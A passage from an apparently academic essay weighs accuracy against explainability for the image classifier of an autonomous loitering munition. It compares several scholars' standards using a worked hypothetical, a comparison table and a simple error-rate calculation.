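An army must not accept a weapon that nobody understands just because it is accurate, but it must not give up accuracy for explanations beyond the minimum either. This is clearer than a general instruction to balance accuracy and explainability. The minimum for *X* is hard to find because *X* has no unit. Kwik and Van Engers offer qualitative guidelines. Judging by their earlier work on foreseeability, the minimum should allow a commander to know how the weapon behaves in his situation and where it is likely to fail.

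Cummings, the engineer whose idea of certifying weapons before use Heller adopted, would give the user even less to interpret. In a 2019 essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, she argues that people who are short of time and overwhelmed with information don't have meaningful control over anything. She says that weapons that hit fixed, mapped targets have replaced error-prone people and are reliable unless someone enters the wrong information. For her, the question is how to divide tasks between people and machines. She did not think autonomous weapons were ready for changing surroundings at the time, but she aimed for a system that at least makes fewer mistakes than people do.

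Heller supports her with research on people who supervise machines. They tend to accept a reliable machine's output, and neither expertise nor warnings eliminate this tendency. If someone keeps reminding them that the machine can be wrong, they may start to ignore it when it is right. The more accurate the weapon becomes, the less likely a supervisor is to catch its remaining errors.

Certifiers still need explanations, because they have to choose which conditions to test, and they have to guess if they don't know why the last version of a weapon failed. If they know that snow caused the failure, they will test the next version in snow, and probably also on sand, ice and wet concrete.

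### One classifier under each standard

Suppose developers give the loitering munition a new and much larger network. Testers show the network and trained gunners pictures of 10,000 civilian vehicles, mixed with pictures of tanks. The gunners choose to attack 200 of the civilian vehicles, and the network chooses to attack 50. Both miss the same share of tanks. Engineers then spend a year studying the network's 50 errors and find nothing that connects them. They can correct one error by removing a shadow from the picture and another by changing the colour of a door. Neither change helps with any other picture. Should an army use this network?

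Someone who favours the same standard would first want to know how well the gunners explained their own errors. Suppose that testers questioned them immediately, and that in 120 of the 200 cases they correctly named what had misled them, such as a pipe that looked like a gun barrel. The network is then more accurate than the gunners but harder to explain. Strictly requiring equal explanation would count against the network, which is not what people usually expect from the parity objection. Supporters of the objection would probably approve the network anyway because it attacks 150 fewer civilian vehicles, but they would then be relying on its performance rather than on how poorly the gunners explain their errors. If the gunners could explain none of their errors, the network would be no worse in any respect, and the parity objection would succeed.

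Günther and Kasirzadeh's standard doesn't automatically exclude the network. The engineers have tried everything feasible, and the standard allows exceptions to its default when following it would sacrifice too much. If the only alternative is to send gunners, the sacrifice is those 150 vehicles. If the developers also had a smaller network that attacked 70 civilian vehicles, nearly all of them vans with ladders on the roof, it would make 20 more errors than the large one, but engineers could explain its errors. That looks like a reasonable sacrifice for transparency, so the smaller network is preferable by Günther and Kasirzadeh's reasoning. A rule like the one the organisation Article 36 proposes, which covers a system's inner workings, might exclude the large network whatever the alternative.

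The standards that tie explanation to a purpose don't all support the same network. Cummings's approach favours the large one, as long as certifiers limit it to conditions like those of the tests. Wood would ask whether handlers can learn when it fails. They can't, because its errors have no pattern they could learn, but they know that errors are rare in the tested conditions. For Kwik and Van Engers, the answer depends on the minimum a commander must know. If it is enough to know that the network attacks about one civilian vehicle in 200, both networks pass, and he should have the more accurate one. He should have the smaller one if he must know *where* the network fails, because the large one doesn't meet that requirement.

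| Standard | Large network or gunners | Large network or small network |
|---|---|---|
| Same explanation as a soldier | Large network, if gunners explain their errors no better | Small network, if gunners can explain most of theirs |
| Performance first | Large network | Large network |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh's default | Probably the large network | Small network |
| Cummings's certification | Large network, in tested conditions | Large network, in tested conditions |
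| Kwik and Van Engers, if a known error rate is enough | Large network | Large network |
| Kwik and Van Engers, if the commander must know where it fails | Gunners | Small network |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. All the verdicts for the large network assume that it will do as well in battle as in the tests. Suppose that a share *q* of the civilian vehicles it meets are in some condition that nobody tested, and that it attacks a share *e* of those. Its overall error rate is then

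(1 − *q*) × 0.005 + *q* × *e*

If the gunners' rate stays at 0.02, the two are equal when

*q* = 0.015 / (*e* − 0.005)

If the network attacks every civilian vehicle in the untested condition, *e* is 1, and its advantage disappears once *q* reaches 1.5 per cent. If it attacks 30 per cent of them, the limit is about 5 per cent. An army confident of staying below these limits has a good reason to use the network. But that confidence is hard to justify when nobody knows what causes the errors, because nobody can then tell which untested conditions are dangerous. The smaller network could have an undiscovered fault too, but the engineers would at least know to look for objects like ladders. Copies of the larger network might also fail together, so the average would understate the worst case.

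Bo's point about joint errors also changes the calculation. If officers come to trust the munition, they may launch it over roads where they would never have let gunners fire. Gunners who watch 1,000 civilian vehicles at an error rate of 2 per cent will attack 20 of them. Munitions that fly over 10,000 at an error rate of 0.5 per cent will attack 50. Every test would show that the munition was more accurate, yet more civilians would be killed. A certificate that states only an error rate wouldn't prevent this, so certifiers would also have to limit how many civilian vehicles may be in the area.

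The choice between the two networks depends partly on when performance is measured. The large network makes 20 fewer errors today, but engineers know what is wrong with the smaller one and can add images of vans with ladders to its training data. If this removes half of its 70 errors without causing new ones, it will make 35, and the army will have the more accurate network because it chose the one it could explain. Giving priority to performance, as Kwik and Van Engers do, might then also favour the smaller network, if a state were allowed to count improvements it could reasonably expect.

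If the errors can't be corrected, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the standard. A family whose car the large network attacked would learn that this happens to about one civilian vehicle in 200, and that nobody knows why it happened to theirs. Someone who judges weapons only by the number of victims will accept this, because the alternative is more families suffering such a loss. Others, who think the family is owed a reason, will accept somewhat more victims in order to give one. Testing can't determine how many more, but a state that sets a minimum for explainability has to answer that question, at least implicitly. If its minimum excludes the large network and admits the small one, the state has accepted up to 20 more mistaken attacks per 10,000 civilian vehicles in order to have explanations.
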